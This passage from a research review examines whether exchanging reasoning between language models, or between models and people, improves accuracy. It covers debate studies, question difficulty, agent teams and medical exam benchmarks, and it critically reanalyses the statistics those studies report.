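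The clearest exception is Llama with Ministral on GSM-Hard, which reached 62.0% after debate, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. This could be a case of combination. But Ministral scored 48.3% when its copies revised without reading each other, so its 20.7% debate score understates what it could do. The mixed team still beat the 48.3% by nearly 14 points, and it would be worth testing whether that lead holds with a higher token limit.

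### Pairs of models and pairs with a person

A person and a model may differ more in what they know than two models do. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. Participants answered alone, discussed the questions in free text and answered again. Pairs of models drawn from Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed 200 exam questions in six messages each, and 30 medical students discussed paediatric questions with GPT-4 Turbo.

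| Pair | Better partner before | Better partner after | Weaker partner before | Weaker partner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 80.3% | 77.7% | 71.9% | 78.0% |
| Student and model | 76.8% | 82.7% | 52.6% | 81.5% |

The accuracies of the two models converged to a level between their starting points. In the mixed pairs, however, both partners ended above the better partner's starting accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo was the better partner in 26 of the 30 pairs, and in those its accuracy rose from 77.4% to 83.0%, so exchanging reasoning with weaker models apparently helped it.

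Sheffer and colleagues attribute the contrast to which questions each partner gets right and how confident it is. A weaker partner can help if it tends to be right on the questions where the stronger one has low confidence, because low confidence then indicates when the stronger partner should adopt the other's answer. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For the models, confidence was the number of repeated samples that gave the same answer, converted to a similar scale.

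To calculate the potential gain, Sheffer and colleagues group the questions by the better partner's confidence. Wherever the weaker partner is more accurate, they multiply its lead by that group's share of all questions, and then add up the results. In the mixed pairs, the better partner had low confidence on 106 of 561 questions. It was right on 24.5% of these and the weaker partner on 67.0%, so the potential gain was

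106/561 × (67.0 − 24.5) ≈ 8.0 points.

The better partner actually gained 5.9 points. In the model pairs, the weaker model was no more accurate than the stronger one at any level of confidence, so the potential gain was zero. The better partners in the mixed pairs also behaved as the explanation requires, adopting the other's answer in 48% of low-confidence disagreements and 9% of high-confidence ones.

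Part of the model's gain could come simply from answering a second time, however. Sheffer and colleagues took GPT-4 Turbo's first answer from the conversation, then separately asked it the same question ten more times. They counted its confidence as low if at most four of the ten answers matched the first. In many of the 106 cases, therefore, the model had happened to give an unusual answer, which it might well have dropped if asked again without a student. The experiment has no control for this. In the model pairs, initial accuracy was averaged over five samples, so it did not depend on a single unlucky answer.

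The students also chose which questions to discuss, and they discussed about a third of them. GPT-4 Turbo's first answer was right on 75% of these, compared with 90% of the questions where students saw its answer but didn't discuss it. They may have chosen to discuss answers that looked odd. When students saw the answer without discussing it, their accuracy rose from 77% to 91%. This looks like transfer, though students weren't randomly assigned to see the answer.

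The best evidence in this study that discussion improves accuracy comes from groups made up only of people. Sheffer and colleagues randomly assigned students either to discuss 42 two-option questions in groups of three or to answer them again alone. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.2% with discussion and from 76.6% to 77.3% without it. The accuracy of the groups' majority vote rose by 6.9 points. Using the dissenter's confidence to choose between the first answers could have added at most 2.9 points, and using both the dissenter's and the majority's confidence could have added at most 5.7, so the students probably also combined partial knowledge.

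It is uncertain how far the explanation applies to other groups. Across 56 pairs and trios, using potential gain to predict the actual gain reduced the prediction error by only 9%. Sheffer and colleagues did not deliberately vary the participants' knowledge, and the settings differ in questions, language and models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful (2024)*, a review of earlier experiments, found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone, which is the opposite of the pattern in the mixed pairs here.

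### Varied first answers and stated confidence

Differing answers and well-judged confidence may be what makes discussion useful. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues tried adding both to copies of one model, with five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B debating for five rounds.

To make the first answers more varied, the researchers drew ten and started the debate with five that included as many different answers as possible. Each copy also stated its confidence in its answer as a score from 0 to 10. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train the copies to give high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones, and to use the others' scores when revising. The table shows their average results over five multiple-choice tests: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge.

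| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote without debate | 71.0% | 64.7% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 71.5% | 66.1% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Debate with both | 72.6% | 67.2% |

Varied first answers raised the accuracy of debate by three to four points, putting it ahead of the vote by 0.5 and 1.4 points. That lead is small for a method that drew ten answers before the debate began, and Zhu and colleagues did not report a vote over all ten.

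The share of debates in which at least one starting answer was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, so the copies used only part of the additional right answers. The improvement is still notable, because choosing for variety usually means dropping repeated answers, which are more often right. If the copies had only counted answers, as in the urn model, accuracy should have fallen.

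Variety alone is a poor predictor of how much debate helps. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the number of different first answers and the gain was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Nilayam and colleagues tried to create variety among copies of Gemma-3-12B by giving them different prompts and temperatures. Compared with identical settings, this raised the share of hard mathematics problems that at least one copy got right from 67.8% to 70.0%, but lowered the best majority score from 67.9% to 63.7%. The changes made the individual answers worse, and debate didn't make up for it.

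The evidence that training for accurate confidence helps is somewhat better. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained copies of the models to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. When both versions started from varied first answers, the confidence reward raised average accuracy by a further 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. Debate with trained confidence also beat the vote on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training data. But the vote used the untrained models, and a vote weighted by the trained confidence scores might have improved accuracy as much without a debate.

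### Could borrowing explain the three-way study?

Transfer may explain some of Yang and Zhao's gains, since they always paired different models, but it cannot explain the gains on their hardest questions. No model scored above 12% alone on those questions, so even perfect copying could have raised the average to only about 15%. The most striking case is Qwen-Plus, which rose from 12% to 59% although none of its partners was more accurate. In Nilayam and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, no receiver gained more than 1.2 points from a weaker peer.

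Their panels also show how often different models recover when both start out wrong, which Li and colleagues had measured only for copies of one model. In the nine original pairings, the receiver then reached the right answer in 2% to 14% of cases. This is higher than the 1% or less that Li and colleagues found on most tests with full reasoning, but far below the 34% needed to produce Yang and Zhao's scores. The rate could be higher on multiple-choice questions, because mathematics problems have no options to eliminate.

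On medium-difficulty questions, borrowing the partner's answers might account for GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain, but not for Qwen-Turbo-Latest's rise from 11% to 75%. Even if Qwen-Turbo-Latest had chosen the right answer whenever either model had it, its accuracy could have reached at most 52%.

Borrowing is most plausible on the low-difficulty questions, where GPT-3.5-Turbo could have reached 57% by copying some answers from its much stronger partners. Qwen-Plus's gain is again harder to explain by borrowing, because it rose from 86% to 96% with partners that averaged 58%. If its errors were independent of its partners', its accuracy would have changed by between −3 and +1 points at the correction and preservation rates that Nilayam and colleagues found in pairings with a weaker peer.

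## How question difficulty changes the effect

Yang and Zhao found that exchanging reasoning improved accuracy less on easy questions than on medium and hard ones. Whether this holds more widely depends partly on how researchers measure difficulty.

### Three meanings of difficulty

Difficulty can be measured by how often the tested models get a question wrong, as Yang and Zhao did. This measure is closely tied to exchange because it indicates how often a peer will be right. But it also labels questions as hard when their answer keys are faulty or a model missed them by bad luck.

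People can also grade how hard questions are, as with the competition problems in MATH, which have levels from 1 to 5. These grades don't depend on the model's luck, but a model can get the same score on a level in very different ways. Suppose it scores 50%. If it always gets the same half of the problems right and the other half wrong, two copies never differ in correctness, so neither has a right answer that the other lacks. If it gets each problem right half the time, independent copies differ in correctness on about half of the problems.

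Finally, researchers may compare an easier benchmark with a harder one. The two usually also differ in subject, problem length and answer format, so a difference in the effect may not be due to difficulty.

### More errors but fewer correct peers

Harder questions leave more errors to correct, but a model that answers wrongly is less likely to have a peer with the right answer. The table shows how these effects combine for two copies of a model that answer independently. It uses the hypothetical rates from the theory section, a correction rate of 0.8 and a preservation rate of 0.4.

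| Accuracy of each copy | Wrong first answers | Wrong with a right peer | Net gain from mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1.8 points |

The gain is largest on questions of medium difficulty. On the hardest questions, nine out of ten wrong answers are paired with another wrong answer. If models recovered the correct answer in 5% of cases where both started wrong, accuracy would rise by about four points on the hardest questions and almost not at all on the easiest, so the pattern depends heavily on a recovery rate that few studies report. The predictions also depend on how peers are assumed to influence each other. Exchange is more beneficial on hard questions under the threshold formula, but on easy ones if the majority has a strong influence.

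Copies of a model disagree more on harder material. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues found that first answers varied more where accuracy was lower, across 62 datasets. But varied answers can all be wrong, which leaves a wrong model with no right answer to adopt.

### Solo accuracy and team gains in tool-using tasks

The best-known claim about difficulty comes from tasks quite unlike exam questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising agents and six benchmarks. The agents had to use tools for tasks such as searching websites or repairing software. Single agents and teams had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

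In the debate teams, three agents exchanged messages over three rounds. In the coordinated teams, another agent directed three workers. The table shows average success on five of the benchmarks, ordered by solo accuracy.

| Benchmark | One agent | Debate team | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
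| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help less as a single agent's accuracy rises, and start to hurt at about 45%. The benchmark results fit this rule only loosely. Debate teams did better than a single agent on Workbench, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded on only 34.4% of command-line tasks, yet coordination lowered this to 27.8%.

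The structure of the task seems to matter more than its difficulty. In Finance Agent, one agent can read company filings while another searches the news, and a third agent's findings can be added later. Making an item in PlanCraft may take three steps in a fixed order, and a team that divides them up uses its budget on messages. An exam question rarely divides into separate research jobs, so the large gain on Finance Agent is weak evidence for a similar gain on exams.

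The 45% figure comes from a regression fitted to all the configurations. One term gives the effect of adding agents, and another adjusts that effect for solo accuracy. They cancel at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average solo accuracy, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. But the 95% interval for the first term, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data barely determine where the effect changes sign.

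Even the downward trend is less certain than the headline claim. The second term is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after adjusting for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues cite another coefficient, which remains significant after the adjustment, as confirmation that team benefits shrink. But that coefficient is positive and mainly reflects that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. The finding that teams prone to spreading errors do relatively worse where single-agent accuracy is high also remains significant, and is better evidence for their claim.

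Chance can also produce a downward trend. The gain is team accuracy minus solo accuracy, so an unluckily low solo score makes a task look harder and the team's gain look larger. This matters most for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each score comes from only 20 tasks. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark from those two benchmarks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

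Three newer models fit the trend on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 went from 45% alone to 48% with its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Taking the best of four kinds of team inflates all three gains somewhat.

### Harder mathematics and weaker models

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared debate without tools with a vote over independent answers, allowing each method at most 16 responses. The easier test was MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and the harder one combined the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Neither test is multiple-choice. The table gives results for eight agents debating for two rounds.

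| Model | MATH500: vote | MATH500: debate | AIME: vote | AIME: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that voting is generally better, but that debate becomes relatively more effective on very hard problems and with weaker models. The AIME results fit this conclusion, since the three smallest models gained from debate and the others did not, but the differences are tiny. A gain of 2.2 points on 60 problems is little more than one extra problem per run, and the two GPT models each ran only once. Debate doubled the AIME accuracy of only the 1.5B model, not the 3B model as Yang and colleagues write.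 The 3B model's best result was 11.1%, with four agents and four rounds.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reports a relative advantage for debate on the harder levels of MATH500 with the 3B model. Since debate and the vote scored almost the same overall, any lead on the harder levels must be offset by a deficit on the easier ones. Debate beat the vote in only 17% of all the comparisons.

They attribute the AIME results to two factors: wrong answers to very hard problems differ so much that no majority forms, and debate lets agents check a rare correct solution. In debates among four copies of the 3B model, final accuracy was 64% on problems where only one copy was right at first. GPT-4o did far worse in Hao and colleagues' test, where one peer was right and three agreed on a wrong answer. The tests differ in many ways, but the lack of answer options in the debates may partly explain the gap.

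Other results are also evidence against a simple rule that exchange helps more on harder tests or with weaker models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen2.5-7B did worse after debate than after revising alone in every subject of MMLU-Hard, by 2.8 points in accounting and 12.5 in college physics. Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker on this test, gained about two points in college mathematics and formal logic. The lead for debate that Wunderlich and colleagues found came from a model with 70 billion parameters. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that accuracy after debate falls as logic puzzles get harder, but the gain from debate could still grow, shrink or stay constant.

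### Choosing which questions to debate

If exchange helps only on some questions, a system could save tokens and avoid harm by debating only those. The simplest way to choose them is by the model's stated confidence. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) starts a debate only when that confidence is below a threshold. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, this method scored 71.18% with 2.5 calls per question, while a single answer and a debate on every question both scored 70.74%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 229 questions, which would make the difference one question.

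In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) found that wrong answers often came with high confidence, so they looked for other signs of doubt. In their system, one agent answers, argues for an alternative and rates its confidence in both. The software extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrasts, readability and the type of question. A small neural network turns these features into a score, and a low score starts a debate among three agents. They trained the network on two other datasets, using labels for whether the first answer was right rather than whether a debate had helped.

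The table gives results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Apart from GSM8K, these tests are multiple choice.

| Test | Single answer | Vote over five | Always debate | iMAD | Tokens: always debate | Tokens: iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 3,348 | 1,010 |
| MedQA | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 4,034 | 1,300 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 6,777 | 2,893 |
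| GSM8K | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 3,446 | 1,025 |

Selective debate used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question, and it kept nearly all of the benefit or improved on it. The five-answer vote may be a weak comparison, because its answers would have been nearly identical if it used Fan and colleagues' default temperature of zero.

On MMLU, the network selected 7.5% of the questions for debate. Debate corrected 87% of the wrong first answers in that group, but only 38% of those among the skipped questions. The signs of doubt therefore helped identify errors that debate could correct, but they missed half of them. Fan and colleagues attribute these misses to short factual questions, where wrong answers often sound fluent and confident.

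In their six tests of debating every question, the gain over a single answer ranged from 1.5 points where the model was right 88% of the time to more than 5 points on the two tests where it was right less than 77% of the time. Debate removed a net 13% to 24% of the errors, with no clear trend by difficulty. The gain was apparently larger on harder tests because there were more errors to begin with.

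### What disagreement predicts

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tried to predict the benefit of debate from disagreement among three independent answers. They used 300 MuSiQue questions and two models with about eight billion parameters. Questions could be answered by a vote or by a debate between two agents in which a moderator gave the final answer.

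When all three answers differed, the vote was seldom right, so debate had few chances to replace a right vote with a wrong one. Hu and colleagues report that such replacements were rare and therefore call these cases safe. The table separates right from wrong votes, with totals calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Three first answers | Llama: wrong votes corrected | Llama: right votes lost | Ministral: wrong votes corrected | Ministral: right votes lost |
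|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 | 5 of 26 | 8 of 72 |
| Two agree | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 | 8 of 52 | 16 of 57 |
| All differ | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 | 14 of 75 | 9 of 18 |

Debate corrected 25% to 28% of Llama's wrong votes and 15% to 19% of Ministral's, regardless of disagreement. When all three of Ministral's answers differed, debate lost half of the few right votes. Disagreement therefore indicates that the vote is probably wrong, but not that debate would correct it. Of the 47 questions on which debate helped Llama, 17 had a unanimous wrong vote, or 36%. (The abstract gives 66%, which is the share without complete disagreement.)

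Debating only when all three answers differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, both within the margin of error. A perfect selector, which picks the correct answer whenever either the vote or debate produced it, would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points. Those figures overstate what any real selector could achieve, because choosing afterwards also captures lucky answers and would show some gain even between two runs of the same method.

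Asking Llama to criticise itself didn't help either. It had to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change it. It changed all 127 unanimous answers, including the 66 right ones. The prompt may have pushed it to change, so this is weak evidence about self-criticism in general.

The contrast with *iMAD* suggests that written reasoning may reveal more than a count of answers. But Fan and colleagues also used a different model, different questions and a trained classifier, and neither study had the model retry the same questions without peers. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, every method could generate up to 960 tokens, but Llama typically used 26 for its three votes combined and 518 for a debate. Some corrections may therefore have come from writing out reasoning rather than from exchanging it.

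### Does the benefit rise steadily with difficulty?

The evidence doesn't establish that the benefit of exchanging reasoning rises steadily with question difficulty. When difficulty is measured by how poorly models do alone, gains are often larger on harder tests, partly because there are more errors to correct. When people rate the difficulty, there is no clear trend. In Hu and colleagues' study, Llama's largest gain from debate over voting was 13 points, on questions that require linking three facts. On questions with two or four facts, debate did slightly worse than voting overall. On harder benchmarks, debate's advantage over voting appears mainly with small models on AIME, where the difference is about one problem.

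A convincing test would have the models answer each of several thousand multiple-choice questions many times. Researchers would check the answer keys and use the models' answers only to sort the questions by difficulty, from almost always right to almost always wrong. They would then collect new first answers, keep them fixed, and compare three ways of producing a final answer: a second attempt alone, a second attempt after reading another model's reasoning, and a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Human difficulty ratings for the same questions would show whether the pattern holds when difficulty is measured by human judgment instead of model accuracy.

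Measuring how the accuracy gain changes with difficulty would require many questions at each difficulty level. If exactly one of the two methods is correct on 10% of questions, then with 1,000 questions per level the standard error is about one percentage point for the gain at each level and 1.4 points for the difference in gain between two levels. With 20 questions per level, these errors would be about seven and ten points.

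For each difficulty level, the researchers would report the share of cases in each first-answer state and how often answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If correction and preservation rates stay constant while the gain changes, difficulty matters mainly because it changes how often a peer is right. If the gain keeps growing on questions that almost every model first gets wrong, models that both start wrong must reach the right answer much more often than they would with a second attempt alone.

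## Studies on medical exam questions

Medical exams can supply thousands of professionally written multiple-choice questions, while Yang and Zhao's comparison used 85. But most studies that use medical exams test complete systems, which combine the exchange of reasoning with specialist roles, a facilitator, web tools or extra model calls.

### A council of GPT-4 instances

Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, tested five instances of GPT-4 on practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The exam's three steps cover basic medical science, clinical knowledge and readiness for independent practice. The researchers used the 325 questions without images or tables from an official 2022 release of 376.

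The five members of this "council" first answer separately. If they disagree, a facilitator, which also runs on GPT-4, summarises each member's reasoning, describes the differences and writes a question about those differences. The members read this text and answer the exam question again, and the process repeats until all five agree. They never see each other's full responses, because those would have used too many tokens.

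One exam question is about how several reflexes change when a woman lies down. The facilitator reported that three members expected pressure sensors in the neck to become more active and that the other two did not. It then asked whether stable blood pressure could reduce the sensors' activity or the rise in pressure would stimulate them regardless. This message showed the members how many peers held each view, and its wording could have steered them towards one answer.

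| Exam | Questions | All five right at first | Majority right at first | Consensus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 94 | 78.7% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Step 2 | 109 | 78.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Step 3 | 122 | 77.0% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| All | 325 | 77.8% | 91.7% | 94.5% |

The consensus beat the majority vote by eight to ten questions, or about three percentage points. (The paper's tables differ by a question in places.)

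Shaikh and colleagues also report a lead of 4 to 16 points over a single GPT-4, but they took the single-model scores from two earlier papers that used other prompts. The first round of their study is a better baseline. If a majority means at least three of the five members, the reported counts imply that the average member answered 87% to 91% of questions correctly in that round. The whole procedure therefore added roughly 4 to 7 points to a single answer, and a vote without discussion would have produced part of that gain.

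### How often discussion corrected a wrong majority

The council discussed 65 questions on which its five members' first answers differed. The majority was wrong on 19 of these, and discussion corrected 10 of the 19, or 53%. On another seven questions, all five members gave the same wrong answer, so the council did not discuss them. Counting those, the council corrected 10 of 26 wrong majorities, or 38%.

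Discussion corrected ten wrong majorities and turned two right ones wrong, an imbalance that is unlikely to be pure chance (p ≈ 0.04). Replacing each vote with a fresh one from the same model would not explain the imbalance either, because fresh votes would on average produce as many corrections as losses. GPT-4o did much worse in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where votes after an exchange were no better than votes after a second attempt.

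However, the council had no second-attempt control, and its members may have improved because the facilitator asked a helpful question or because they reasoned for longer. A vote over more answers might also have corrected some of the wrong majorities. Questions that went to discussion took about three rounds on average, including the first, so together the members wrote about ten more answers to each. Drawing those ten answers independently would have allowed a vote over 15 and used less computation than the discussion, which also needed the facilitator.

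Shaikh and colleagues write that instances with a wrong first answer later gave the right one 85% of the time. Most of these corrections probably came from instances joining a majority that was already right, since 44 of the 54 discussions that ended in the right answer began with such a majority.

The council discussed three questions that no member had answered correctly at first, and it got all three wrong. This fits the low recovery rate in other experiments when both models were wrong at first, but three questions are weak evidence. Even if the recovery rate were the 34% that Yang and Zhao's results require, the council would fail on all three 29% of the time.

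A better test of whether models can eliminate wrong options is to replace the right option with "None of the other answers". *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers did this to MedQA questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 49%. A model has to reject every other option to choose the new one, and GPT-4o often failed to do this, even though it usually chose the right answer when it was listed.

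### Agent frameworks on questions that models miss

*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 862 difficult questions chosen from eight medical datasets. The researchers kept questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly, then sampled up to 100 from each of nine subsets. Four medical students also rated 180 questions by the number of reasoning steps required. They generally rated the difficult questions as requiring more steps than the others, so the models' wrong answers are not the only evidence that these questions are difficult.

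Shao and colleagues removed 21 faulty candidate questions after the students' review, including five with wrong answer keys. One of those keys named the wrong nerve for chewing. The preprint, *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), illustrates multi-step reasoning with a MedQA question about a dashed line in a graph, which a model that receives only the text can't see.

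Two of the tested frameworks have agents discuss a question. MedAgents gives the agents specialist roles, and MDAgents adapts how they collaborate to the difficulty of the question. The table compares both with a direct answer, a single chain of thought and a vote over several chains. The figures are averages over the nine subsets, and those for direct answers are calculated from the separate subset scores.

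| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Vote | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% | 19.7% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | 25.4% | 28.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 28.0% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that agent frameworks improve both ordinary models and those trained to reason at length. For the discussion frameworks, this conclusion depends on comparing them with direct answers. MedAgents scored lower than a single chain of thought with all four models, and MDAgents did with three. Most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from having the model write out its reasoning.

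The way Shao and colleagues selected the questions also makes direct answers a poor baseline. If a question was included partly because a model's direct answer was wrong, almost any change of prompt gives that model another chance at it. The vote is at a disadvantage too, because pooling answers often lowers accuracy on questions that models usually get wrong.

The exception is o3-mini, which scored 2.2 points higher with MDAgents than with a chain of thought, a difference of about 19 questions. The three runs of each method varied by around one point, so the gain may be real. But o3-mini also reached 34.5% with a prompt that has one model play several personas, so most of the gain did not require separate agents.

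Cost is another argument for a single reasoning model. Shao and colleagues measured the price of input and output tokens and found that GPT-4o with various agent methods scored 25% to 30% at 10 to 100 times the cost of cheaper configurations. When o3-mini answered directly, it scored about 28% at roughly a tenth of the cost of the GPT-4o systems. Adding MDAgents to o3-mini gave the highest accuracy of any combination but cost more than a chain of thought.

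### Tools and exchange

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) used the same 862 questions to test OpenManus, an open-source agent system that can browse the web, run code and edit files. OpenManus ran on Meta's Llama-4, so the researchers could compare it with Llama-4 answering directly.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
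|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 23.2% | 276 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 28.8% | 274 |
| OpenManus with Llama-4 | 30.3% | 29,150 |

OpenManus was 7.1 points more accurate than Llama-4 alone, a statistically significant difference, and used about 106 times as many tokens. Its lead over GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of exchange, because OpenManus can look up facts that are not in the model's weights. A web search might even find the exam question and its answer, since the source datasets are public. OpenManus also took up to ten reasoning steps, while Llama-4's 276 tokens left little room for written reasoning, as the questions alone average 147 tokens. In Shao and colleagues' test, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.3 points over a direct answer, without tools or other agents. Written reasoning could therefore explain a gain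 as large as OpenManus's.

Liu and colleagues could isolate the effect of sharing reasoning by giving one Llama-4 agent the same tools and number of steps, then adding a second agent that reads its reasoning. Without this comparison, their result is evidence only about the system as a whole.

### A larger gain on MedQA

Among these medical studies, *MediHive* (Wang and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence for exchange because every method ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. Five agents choose specialist roles, and each gives an answer with a confidence score. If agreement falls below a threshold such as 80%, they debate. All agents then read the accumulated reasoning and revise their answers over one or more rounds. If they still disagree, a vote weighted by confidence decides the answer.

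| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Vote over chains of thought | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Debate, following Du and colleagues | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| MedAgents | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| MediHive | 84.3% | 78.4% |

MediHive's lead over MedAgents on MedQA is about eight questions if Wang and Yang used the standard test of 1,273, so it could easily be chance. Even without specialist roles, ordinary debate beat the vote by 6.6 points on MedQA and 6.1 on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. These leads are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

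They are also much larger than the 0.6 points that Li and colleagues' small model gained on MedQA over a second attempt. A model with 70 billion parameters may judge arguments better, but Wang and Yang did not test a second attempt for comparison or give the methods equal compute. MediHive makes at least 20 agent calls per question to choose and refine roles, answer, and revise, and a debate adds about ten more. Wang and Yang don't state how many answers the vote pooled.

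Wang and Yang's tests of individual components don't isolate the effect of exchange either. MedQA accuracy fell to 81.5% without the step in which agents choose roles, and to 82.4% without confidence weighting. They did not remove the debate or the later revisions, because they consider these part of the system's basic structure. But the system stores the agents' first answers, so a vote over them would show how much the later rounds added.

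The results for MedAgents are hard to reconcile. MedAgents beat a chain of thought by 10.5 points in Wang and Yang's test on MedQA but scored slightly lower than it with every model in Shao and colleagues' test. MedAgents might help mainly on questions of moderate difficulty, which Shao and colleagues excluded. Differences in the models, prompts and implementations could also be responsible. Running one implementation on both sets of questions would be a simple way to find out.

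### How much room current models leave

GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Florea and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5 (2025), alone on official USMLE practice questions. It scored 93.3% on Step 1, 97.5% on Step 2 and 94.9% on Step 3, or about 95% overall, roughly the same as the GPT-4 council. GPT-4o alone scored about 92%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 376 questions, apparently including those that Shaikh and colleagues left out, so the comparison with the council is approximate.

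Scores on MedQA are just as high. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs new models on it because the best models' scores are so close. In April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard with 96.5%, followed by GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.4% each.

A model that scores 96.5% misses about 45 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. If an exchange corrected 38% of those errors, as the GPT-4 council did with its wrong majorities, accuracy would rise by about 1.3 points, before subtracting any correct answers it changed to wrong ones. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of the remaining errors are likely due to faulty answer keys, and copies of a strong model often agree on the rest.

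Models have more room to improve on harder medical exams. The text questions of MedXpertQA cover specialist knowledge and have ten options each. GPT-5 alone scored 57% on those that mainly test reasoning and 55% on those that mainly test understanding.
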